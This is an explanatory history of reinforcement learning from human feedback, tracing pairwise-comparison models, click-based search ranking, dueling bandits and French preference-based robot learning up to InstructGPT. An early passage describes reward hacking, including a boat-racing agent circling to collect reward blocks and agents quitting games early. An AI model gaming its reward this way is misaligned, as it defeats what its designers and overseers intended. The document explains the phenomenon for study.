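# The origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback, from university preference learning to InstructGPT

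## Reinforcement learning, reward models and pairwise comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Usually people compare two things the system has done and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce behaviour that this model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also depend on it.

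Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote two papers that give different accounts of where the method came from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint work of OpenAI and DeepMind, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. It says that its algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers, from 2012 and 2014, by Riad Akrour, Michèle Sebag and colleagues in France. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, also traces RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, but the earliest paper it cites for that origin is the one from 2017. The parts of the method differ greatly in age, and the oldest goes back to the 1920s, so judging how much the company method owed to university research requires examining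 each part separately.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A robot that wipes a table receives an observation at each step, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as moving its sponge to the left. The robot's policy is the rule that chooses the action. Today a policy is usually a neural network, and it usually assigns probabilities to actions. If there is a crumb to the left of the sponge, for example, the robot might move the sponge left with probability 0.8. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions produced when the robot follows its policy for a while, and a trajectory segment is a short piece of that sequence.

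A reward function gives each step a number. Suppose a step earns 1 if it removes a crumb, −5 if it knocks over a glass, and 0 otherwise. A three-step trajectory that removes a crumb, moves the sponge and removes another crumb earns 1, 0 and 1. The sum of these rewards, 2, is the return. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor once for every step before it. With a factor of 0.9, the same trajectory has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

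The same vocabulary applies to language models. The policy gives a probability to each possible next word, and a finished answer corresponds to the trajectory. Ouyang and colleagues gave their model one prompt at a time, let it write one answer, and had a reward model score the answer as a whole.

The crumb example is easy only because it assumes that something already counts crumbs. A real robot's reward has to be a function of its camera pixels and joint sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues named cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is unclear how to write such a function. A designer can write a rough substitute, but reinforcement learning will then maximise the substitute. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) illustrated this with a boat-racing computer game, an example that DeepMind (2020) later summarised. The designers wanted the boat to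 finish the race quickly, but the agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, because this brought more reward than racing. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call such behaviour by its common name, reward hacking, and mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

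Text may have no correct result to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. Which poem is better depends on the reader, whereas a question about who is president has a right answer.

### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

When nobody can write a reward function for a task, people can still provide information about the reward, for example by demonstrating the task. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that observed behaviour is optimal and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng proposed it for tasks such as driving, where an expert can show how to balance several aims more easily than specify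 it in writing.

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Few people could steer a non-human robot with many joints through a backflip, but most could recognise one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it is hard for a system trained this way to outperform its demonstrator, that the same demonstrations usually fit more than one reward function, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

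A person can instead watch the system and give it a numerical rating, say 7 out of 10. In principle a rating carries more information than a comparison, since it also records how good the behaviour was, but in practice people's ratings drift. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They also ran a test in which a program, rather than a person, gave the reward model either the true total reward of each clip or only which of two clips had earned more. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made exact totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest where human scores are unreliable or rewards differ greatly in scale, but it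 does not hold for every task.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but a comparison only shows which of two options a person prefers. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone addressed a similar problem in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which considered people comparing specimens of handwriting or children's drawings. A person shown the same pair twice does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens were in quality. He proposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The fluctuations rarely reverse the choice when two specimens are far apart in quality, but often do when they are close. In the simplest version of the theory, a judge who prefers A to B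 in 73 per cent of trials places A about 0.87 units above B, where one unit is the standard deviation of each specimen's fluctuation.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. If A has score r_A and B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Bradley and Terry wrote the formula with positive "worths", so that the chance of choosing A is A's worth divided by the two worths together. The score is the logarithm of the worth. Thurstone's model has a normal curve where this one has a logistic curve, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two usually give very similar results.

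Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that his interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural scale and tasters tire quickly. In a small example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 once in ten comparisons and the other two diets seven times each. The second judge chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The pooled judgements give worths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, and a statistical test shows no clear difference between the diets. A separate test shows that the judges clearly disagreed, so pooling had hidden two definite and opposed tastes. The same can happen to a language model's reward model, which Lambert and colleagues describe as trained on the combined preferences of many crowdworkers.

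In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an assumption about choice in general, that the chance of picking an option from any set is its worth divided by the total worth of the set. This means the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. For a set of two, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues show that the model also forces odds to multiply. If people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, then under the model they must prefer A to C by six to one. No setting of the scores can fit a group of people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer tests well, and where it failed, one of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

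### Fitting a reward model

In a taste test, every product has its own score, which the statistician estimates from its wins and losses. Mathematicians still study how best to calculate such scores, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists the alignment of AI systems among the uses of ranking from comparisons. But a robot or a language model rarely produces exactly the same behaviour twice, so a list of scores for past behaviour would be useless for scoring new behaviour. A reward model replaces the list with a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a clip or an answer and returns a score, even for behaviour that nobody has compared. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts for its steps.

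The network learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. If the person chooses B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is −ln(0.27) = 1.31.

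Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the chosen clip's score up and the rejected clip's score down. An unexpected choice changes the model more than an expected one, because the strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B.

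The result depends only on the difference between the scores, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(r_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 102 | 101 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

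Thurstone had already remarked that the zero point of a scale built from pairwise comparisons is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, so they shifted their reward model's scores to make answers written by people average zero. In reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory doesn't change which policy is best. The arbitrary zero point does mean that comparisons alone can't show whether the preferred answer was good, since a person who sees two poor answers still picks one.

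### The method in four steps

With these parts in place, the whole method fits into a short list.

1. Produce behaviour. The current policy acts, and the system records the trajectories or answers.
2. Compare. A person sees two of the recorded segments or answers and picks the better one.
3. Fit a reward model. The network's scores move towards values that predict the person's choices.
4. Train the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more reward from the reward model.

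The new policy then produces new behaviour, and the cycle can start again. In the 2017 method, all four steps ran at the same time. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons before the reinforcement learning began, and started from a model already trained to imitate answers written by people.

Steps 2 and 3 would in theory be unnecessary if a person rewarded the system after every action, but Christiano and colleagues' systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone could watch. With a reward model, people judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the model scored the rest.

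Kaufmann and colleagues point out that step 3 trains the reward model to predict people's choices between behaviours they have seen, but step 4 uses it as a target to maximise. A reward model can therefore predict well and still lead the policy to behave poorly. Several refinements address this mismatch or reduce the human time needed. Between steps 1 and 2, active query selection picks the comparisons expected to be most informative. In step 4, the KL penalty reduces the reward as a language model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting model.

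### What would count as a debt

The clearest evidence that company researchers adopted any of these steps from university research is a published acknowledgement. Christiano and colleagues named the French work and wrote that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Researchers have little reason to invent such an influence. When a paper doesn't mention earlier work, it is harder to tell whether that work influenced it. Lambert observes that writing on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although both learn a reward function from people, and he attributes this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method.

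Use of the same technique is weaker evidence of influence, because two groups facing the same problem may have found it independently. Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry later found it independently, and by Bradley's account so did L. R. Ford in 1957. A shared technique is stronger evidence when the later group is known to have read the earlier one's work, or when the two methods also share details that the problem did not require.

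Finally, two lines of work may share people, as authors, supervisors or readers of drafts. Christiano and colleagues thanked Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, among others, for reading drafts of the 2017 paper. Both had co-written a 2016 paper on learning a reward function from scores, which the 2017 paper lists among earlier work. This shows contact with an existing line of research, but not what the two readers contributed. Their comments could have changed anything from the algorithm to the wording of a paragraph.

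## Learning from clicks and from duels between options

Unlike Bradley's tasters, people who use a search engine may not realize they are making comparisons, but they do so when they scan a list of links and click some but not others. The engine can easily record these choices. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), the Cornell University computer scientist Thorsten Joachims used such records as training data.

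### From clicks to preferences

A click does not show that a page is good, because users rarely look far down a list and may click a mediocre link without seeing a better one at rank 50. Joachims pointed to records from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER had used three ranking methods that differed substantially in quality when people judged them directly, but the average rank of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users seemed to click the most promising links they saw, however good or bad those were.

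A click carries information about the links above it. Suppose a user skips results 1 and 2 and clicks result 3. If they read from the top, they saw the first two links and decided against them. Joachims's rule records two preferences, 3 over 1 and 3 over 2. It records nothing about result 4, which the user may not have seen. In Joachims's example, the user clicked results 1, 3 and 7, which gives five pairs: 3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6.

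To learn from such pairs, Joachims devised the ranking support vector machine. It describes how well a page matches a query with a list of numbers, called features, such as the page's rank in Google or the similarity between the query and the page's title. The page's score is a weighted sum of these features. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

½ w·w + C × (sum of the penalties for all pairs)

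where the penalty for a pair is 1 minus the preferred page's lead in score, or zero if the lead is more than 1. A lead of 1.5 costs nothing, a lead of 0.4 costs 0.6, and a deficit of 1 costs 2. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets the balance between the two terms.

The ranking support vector machine learns a scoring function of the same form as a reward model, and only the penalty differs. The reward model's cross-entropy loss keeps pushing two scores apart however large the gap, whereas the support vector machine's penalty stops pushing them apart once the preferred option leads by 1.

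Every pair the click rule produces puts a lower link above a higher one, so a ranking function could satisfy all the pairs by reversing each list. Joachims also added 50 artificial preferences for every clicked link, each placing it above another candidate link picked at random. These stabilised the training and kept the new ranking fairly close to the original ones. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose.

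Joachims tested the method with Striver, a program that forwarded each query to Google and four other search engines and re-ranked the links they returned. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it in autumn 2001. After 260 queries with clicks, Joachims trained the ranking function and compared it with Google's ranking on 88 new queries. Users clicked more of the learned function's top links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. On the other 46, they clicked equally many from each ranking or none at all. The difference was statistically significant, but the users were few and had similar interests, and the learned function gave its second-largest weight to whether a link was in Google's top ten. The experiment is therefore better evidence that clicks can adapt an existing ranking to a group of users than that clicks can replace one.

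### Eye tracking and interleaved rankings

The click rule assumes that people read from the top and see the links they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues examined this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking users' eyes and comparing their clicks with manual relevance judgements. They found clicks "informative but biased". Clicks were hard to interpret as absolute judgements, but the preferences derived from them were reasonably accurate on average. An individual preference can still be wrong, so a learner needs many.

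Joachims, Radlinski and colleagues (2007) extended the result in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations in Web search*, finding that the preferences were also accurate between results from different queries when a user had reworded a search. A gift from Google helped pay for the work, and co-author Laura Granka had by then moved from Stanford to Google. Google was therefore involved in university research on learning from comparisons ten years before the OpenAI–DeepMind paper.

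Clicks can also be used to compare two whole rankings. In the Striver test, Joachims mixed the learned ranking with Google's into a single list, a technique now called interleaving. Wherever a user stops in the list, the numbers of links they have seen from the top of each ranking differ by at most one. The links look alike, so the user cannot tell which ranking each came from. In one example, the user clicked three of the top four links from ranking A but only one of the top four from ranking B, so A won the comparison.

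The usual alternative is a split test, which shows ranking A to half the users and ranking B to the other half, then compares some measure of their behaviour. *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics* describes trials of eight such measures, including the number of clicks and how often users reworded their queries, on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. None of the eight reliably reflected the quality of the results at the sample sizes studied, but paired tests adapted from sensory analysis, the field of taste tests, did. The researchers' main explanation, according to *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), a blog post on the original experiments, is that searchers can express a relative preference more easily. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012)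 later studied interleaving with data from two major commercial search engines.

### The dueling bandit problem

Interleaving can show which of two rankings users prefer, but a company may have dozens to choose from. Testing every pair thoroughly would expose many users to poor results. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a search engine that a supplier installs on a new customer's internal network. The engine has K built-in ranking functions and must use clicks to determine which one suits this customer.

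In a dueling bandit problem, the algorithm picks two options at each step and learns only which one won, not by how much or how either would have fared against a third. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. For each pair of options, one beats the other with a fixed probability that the algorithm does not know. The margin is the amount by which this probability exceeds one half, so an option that wins 60 per cent of its duels against another has a margin of 0.1 over it.

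Regret measures how much the search costs the users. At each step, Yue and colleagues added the best option's margin over the first chosen option to its margin over the second:

regret = sum over all steps of [margin(best, first) + margin(best, second)]

The regret of a step is zero only when the algorithm compares the best option with itself, which in practice means showing users only that option. Yue and colleagues called this measure strong regret and also defined weak regret, which counts only the smaller of the two margins. The algorithm never observes either kind of regret, because computing them requires knowing which option is best.

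Their method, Interleaved Filter, assumes that the options have a true order from best to worst. It also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C is at least as large as either of the other two margins and no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.7. The second version of Interleaved Filter has 10,000 steps. If wins occur exactly in proportion to these probabilities, it proceeds as follows.

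1. It draws a candidate at random, say C.
2. It runs duels between C and each of the others in turn. After t duels with an opponent, it allows an error of √(ln(TK²)/t) either side of the observed share of wins, where T is 10,000 and K is 3. After 100 duels the allowance is 0.34, so A's 70 per cent is not yet conclusive.
3. After 286 duels with each opponent, the allowance falls just below 0.20. A's lead over C is now conclusive, so A becomes the candidate and C drops out.
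4. It also discards any option that was losing to the old candidate. B won 60 per cent of its duels with C, so B stays.
5. It clears the records and runs duels between A and B. A's 60 per cent becomes conclusive after 1,141 duels, and B drops out.
6. It uses A for the remaining 8,287 steps.

Each duel between C and A adds 0.2 to the strong regret, each duel between C and B adds 0.3, and each duel between A and B adds 0.1. The three pairs contribute 57, 86 and 114 respectively, for a total of about 257. Picking a random pair at every step would have led to a regret of about 2,000. Yue and colleagues proved that the expected regret of this version grows at most in proportion to K log T divided by the margin between the best two options. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

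### When no option is best

If C instead beats A with probability 0.6 and the other probabilities stay the same, the preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit this cycle. Interleaved Filter still returns a winner, but which one depends on the option it randomly draws first. If it starts with C, B replaces C and A drops out, so it returns B. By the same steps, it typically returns C if it starts with A, and A if it starts with B.

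A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time, and this cycle has none. A Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of winning against the others. Here all three tie at 0.5. The two definitions can also disagree when there is no cycle, as in this example:

| Option | Chance against A | Chance against B | Chance against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
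| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because it almost always beats C. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues argued for the Condorcet winner, since users choosing between A and B would usually take A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of duels between all pairs would put B first, because its best-fitting scores reproduce each option's total number of wins, and B has the most. A reward model trained on such data could therefore favour an answer that usually loses to another in direct comparison.

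*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys definitions of a winner that still work when there is no Condorcet winner. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options, though several may tie. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that wins at least half its duels against any single option. In the cycle above, the mixture picks A, B and C with equal probability.

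Zoghi and colleagues checked how often these problems arise among 64 simple rankers, each of which ordered documents by a single feature. They ran 4,000 interleaved comparisons for every pair, using clicks simulated from human relevance labels. The chance that a group drawn from the 64 had a Condorcet winner was above 97 per cent at every group size. The chance of a complete order without cycles fell rapidly as the groups grew. Cycles were therefore common but seldom involved the best ranker. Real users might behave differently from the simulated ones.

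These cycles affect the guarantees. Yue and Joachims had already relaxed the condition on the size of the margins in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, but their regret bound contains the seventh power of γ, a factor that measures how badly the options violate that condition. In Zoghi and colleagues' test with 16 rankers, γ was 4.85, which multiplies the bound by about 63,000. Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm needs only a Condorcet winner. It picks a candidate that, given the results so far, might still beat every other option, then compares it with the opponent that has the best plausible chance of beating it.

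### How close this comes to RLHF

Yue and colleagues justified duels with cases such as the taste of food, where quality has no natural scale but comparisons are easy. Christiano and colleagues gave much the same reason for asking people to compare video clips, but they cited neither Joachims nor Yue. For the formula that turns choices into scores, they cited Bradley and Terry, Luce, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Arpad Elo's chess ratings. The search researchers' paired tests and Bradley's work both go back to taste tests, so the two lines of research may have the idea in common because of this shared origin, not because one influenced the other.

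The search methods also lack two main parts of RLHF, sequences of actions and a policy trained on a learned reward. A robot's first movement affects every later one, whereas the basic dueling bandit problem assumes that earlier duels have no effect on later win probabilities. Joachims's ranking function learns a score, but the search engine only uses it to sort existing pages. Interleaved Filter learns no score and eliminates options from a list. Yue and Joachims came closer to policy training in a 2009 paper on rankers with continuously adjustable settings. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, the paper assumes that each setting has a hidden utility, which determines its chance of winning through the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm tries a small random change to the current settings and uses a duel to decide whether to move in that direction, so it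 improves behaviour from comparisons without a reward model.

Dueling bandit algorithms also try to minimise regret, which counts every poor option shown to a user, whereas Christiano and colleagues tried to ask as few questions as possible. They could show a person a poor clip, such as one of a robot falling over, without doing any harm. Their method is closer to Joachims's 2002 work, which trained a scoring function on comparisons between individual results, than to dueling bandits, which usually compare whole ranking functions.

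Dueling-bandit research may have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind indirectly. Eyke Hüllermeier, a co-author of the dueling-bandit survey, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on preference-based reinforcement learning with Johannes Fürnkranz and others, which Christiano and colleagues cited. This shows that the two university fields shared people, but not that dueling-bandit algorithms reached either company. More recently, *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) explicitly connects dueling bandits with learning from human feedback, citing both Yue and Joachims's 2009 paper and OpenAI's work on summarisation from human feedback.

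Christiano and colleagues also cited *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), in which an expert ranked a robot's latest policy against earlier ones. The algorithm estimated from these rankings how good any policy would be, and the robot used the estimate to build its next candidate.

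## Learning from an expert's ranking of robot behaviour at INRIA

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked in Orsay, near Paris, in a joint team of INRIA (the French national institute for computer science), the research organisation CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. Their problem came from swarm robotics, which tries to build reliable systems out of many small robots that may each be unreliable. The European swarm robotics project Symbrion funded Akrour's work.

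The designer of a swarm may know what the whole group should do, but a reward function has to score each robot. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* likens this to working out how a single ant should behave so that the colony completes its task. Demonstrations are also difficult, since nobody knows the right behaviour for one robot and a person can hardly take a swarm robot's place. Simulators are less useful than usual because the computation they need grows faster than the number of robots, and because manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ slightly from one another.

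An expert can watch two runs and say which one came closer to the goal. *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, 2013) lists methods by what they require from people, starting with reward functions and demonstrations. The team's 2011 and 2012 work needed only a knowledgeable teacher, and its newest work at the time allowed that teacher to be only "moderately reliable".

### Preference-based policy learning

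The 2011 method starts with two policies, which the expert puts in order. It then repeats four steps.

1. Demonstrate. The robot runs a new policy for a fixed number of time steps while the expert watches.
2. Rank. The expert places the new run among the earlier ones.
3. Estimate. An algorithm uses the rankings to fit a function that predicts the return of any policy.
4. Search. The robot tries out variations of its best policy on its own and selects one to demonstrate next.

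In the team's experiments, the policy was a small neural network that turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. Predicting the return directly from the network's weights works badly, because a tiny change in the weights can send the robot along a completely different route. Features such as the distance to the target were also unavailable, since a robot without a simulator cannot measure them. The algorithm therefore described each policy by the robot's log of sensor and motor values.

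It sorted the log into "sensori-motor states". The first reading becomes a state, and any later reading that differs clearly from all existing states becomes a new one. Each run is represented as a list of the fractions of time the robot spent in each state. When the robot discovers a new state, all earlier runs get a zero for it, so the old rankings remain usable.

The estimated return is a weighted sum of these fractions. Suppose the log contains three states. One run spends 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its time in them, and another spends 20, 30 and 50 per cent. With weights of −1, 0 and 2, the first run scores −0.4 and the second 0.8. The team found the weights with the ranking support vector machine, which Joachims had devised for search results. Research on clicks therefore contributed to the work that Christiano and colleagues took as their model, although their 2017 method did not use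 the ranking support vector machine.

Each weight works like a reward for spending one time step in that state, so the estimate is a simple reward model. The weights can fall as well as rise during training. A state halfway to the target is valuable until a run gets further, and then loses its value.

For the search, the robot made seven random variations of its current policy, ran them all and kept the best. In the maze experiment it repeated this ten times before the next demonstration, so the expert watched roughly one run for every 70 that the robot tried. The estimate gives undiscovered states no weight and so provides no reason to explore. The algorithm therefore added a bonus for being unlike earlier demonstrations, and measured the difference between two runs as

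difference = (a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c))

where a is the number of states that only the first run visited, b the number that only the second visited, and c the number that both visited. Two runs through exactly the same states have a difference of −1. Two runs that visit four states each and share one have a difference of 5/4 = 1.25. The bonus was the difference from the most similar earlier demonstration, multiplied by a factor that grew after a successful demonstration and shrank after a failure.

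The team proved that the method converges for one artificial problem, a row of N states in which the robot must reach the right-hand end. Each new policy has at least a 1/(eN) chance of getting exactly one state further than the best so far, or about 3.7 per cent with ten states. When a policy does so, the algorithm selects it for demonstration.

### The maze and the pair of robots

The method was meant to work without a simulator, but the team tested it in one so that others could reproduce the results. A program replaced the expert and ranked the runs by a fixed rule.

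In the first experiment, a robot had to cross a maze. Its sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so all places far from a wall gave the same readings. The program ranked runs higher if they came closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robot reached the target after an average of 39 demonstrations over 41 repetitions. A control version without a return estimate, which put its candidates directly to the expert, needed 140. The estimate reduced the number of demonstrations by filtering out unpromising policies before anyone had to judge them. Estimating the return from the network's weights instead of the log did not reduce the number.

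In the second experiment, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. The program counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the other was nearby. Under most policies, the robots wandered apart, and their sensors could hardly distinguish another robot from an obstacle. Here the method needed about a tenth as many calls to the expert as the control version.

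The team also compared the method with novelty search, which ignores the rankings and looks for behaviour unlike any seen before. Novelty search did worse than the control version in both robot experiments. But on a grid of only 16 squares, it found the best policy by about the 20th demonstration, while preference-based policy learning took about 30. An expert's rankings are therefore most useful when there are too many possible behaviours to try them all.

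### Choosing the next demonstration

The bonus for unfamiliar behaviour was a rule of thumb. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced it with an estimate of how much the next run would help. The paper also simplified the expert's task to saying whether the new run was better than the best one so far.

The criterion came from research on recommending products. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, considered a system that shows a user several products and asks which one they prefer. They proved that, under very general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, explained that a good set of recommendations has to contain diverse items, which also make a good question.

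After a few rankings, many different sets of weights still agree with everything the expert has said. For each of them, the expected utility of selection takes the score of the new run or of the best run so far, whichever is higher, and then averages the results:

expected utility of selection = average over all remaining weights of max(score of new run, score of best run)

Suppose only two sets of weights remain, both equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under each.

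| New run | Score under first weights | Score under second weights | Average score | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Z | 4 | −10 | −3 | 5 |

The criterion selects Y, although X has the higher average. If Y turns out to be poor, the expert will still prefer the old run, so the criterion counts only Y's chance of being better. Z's score differs most between the two sets of weights, but under both it scores below the best run, so showing it to the expert would gain nothing. The criterion therefore ignores uncertainty that does not affect which behaviour is best.

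With hundreds of sensori-motor states, averaging over all remaining weights takes too much computation. APRIL fits the support vector machine twice instead, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had preferred the old one. This gives two sets of weights, w⁺ and w⁻, and the approximate criterion is

(score of new run under w⁺) / F(w⁺) + (score of best run under w⁻) / F(w⁻)

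where F is the quantity that the support vector machine minimises. F is large when the imagined answer fits badly with the earlier rankings, so 1/F serves as a rough measure of how likely that answer is. Because chance events can make the same policy behave differently each time, the algorithm averages the result over several runs.

Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial ranking problems with 10 to 100 dimensions. It came close to a direct estimate based on 10,000 sampled sets of weights. As the number of dimensions grew, however, it became less accurate, and choosing at random came to perform as well. The approximation also lacks the theoretical guarantees of the original criterion.

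They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two simulated problems. In the mountain car problem, a car has to build momentum to climb out of a valley. In the cancer problem, the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity. A program again played the expert, and in the cancer problem it chose whichever treatment ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity.

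Inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert's demonstration and found the best policy after about seven rounds on the mountain car and two on the cancer problem. Averaged over 101 repetitions, APRIL started without a demonstration and caught up after 15 rounds on both problems. CMA-ES, a general-purpose search algorithm, did not catch up on either. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a couple of dozen yes-or-no judgements could be enough to learn a competent policy. But both policies had only two inputs, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

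### An expert who makes mistakes

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that APRIL's assumption of error-free answers hardly held when the team moved to a real robot. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) explained in *Programming by Feedback* that errors are likely both early and late in training because the expert has little difference between runs to judge by. The runs are all about equally bad at first and about equally good towards the end.

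Their solution was a model of the expert's errors. Let z be the true difference in quality between runs A and B. If z is larger than a threshold δ, the expert always prefers A, and if it is below −δ, the expert always prefers B. In between,

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + z / (2δ)

With a threshold of 0.4, a difference of 0.1 gives a 62.5 per cent chance of a correct answer, and a difference of 0.4 makes it certain. The Bradley–Terry model always leaves some chance of error.

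Nobody knows an expert's threshold in advance, and it may change as the expert gets tired or has second thoughts. The model therefore treats the threshold as a new random number for every answer, with all values from 0 to a maximum M equally likely. Averaging over these values gives, for differences smaller than M,

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

If M is 0.5, a difference of 0.1 now gives a 76 per cent chance of a correct answer. The algorithm uses this formula to calculate how well each possible set of weights fits all the answers so far. It treats a set that contradicts an answer by less than M as less plausible but does not rule it out, so one mistake by the expert need not eliminate the right weights.

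The team tested the method on four tasks, one of which involved Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall.

| Task | Goal | Comparisons needed on average | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 25 squares | Reach a target square | 30 | 21 |
| Cartpole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | 48 |
| Bicycle | Ride without falling over | 15 | 21 |
| Nao, 13 states | Reach a target posture, such as a raised hand | 10 | 5 |
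| Nao, 20 states | The same, with a longer route to the target | 24 | 5 |

For comparison, the 2012 method of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli needed about 15 queries for the cartpole and about 20 for the bicycle.

These numbers depend heavily on how the system described a run. For the cartpole, it used nine features, each centred on a combination of the pole's angle and speed. One of them lay close to the balanced position, so the system only had to learn from the expert's answers that this feature mattered most. For the grid, it used the time spent in each square, which does not show which squares are neighbours. Akrour and colleagues blamed this description for the relatively slow learning on the grid.

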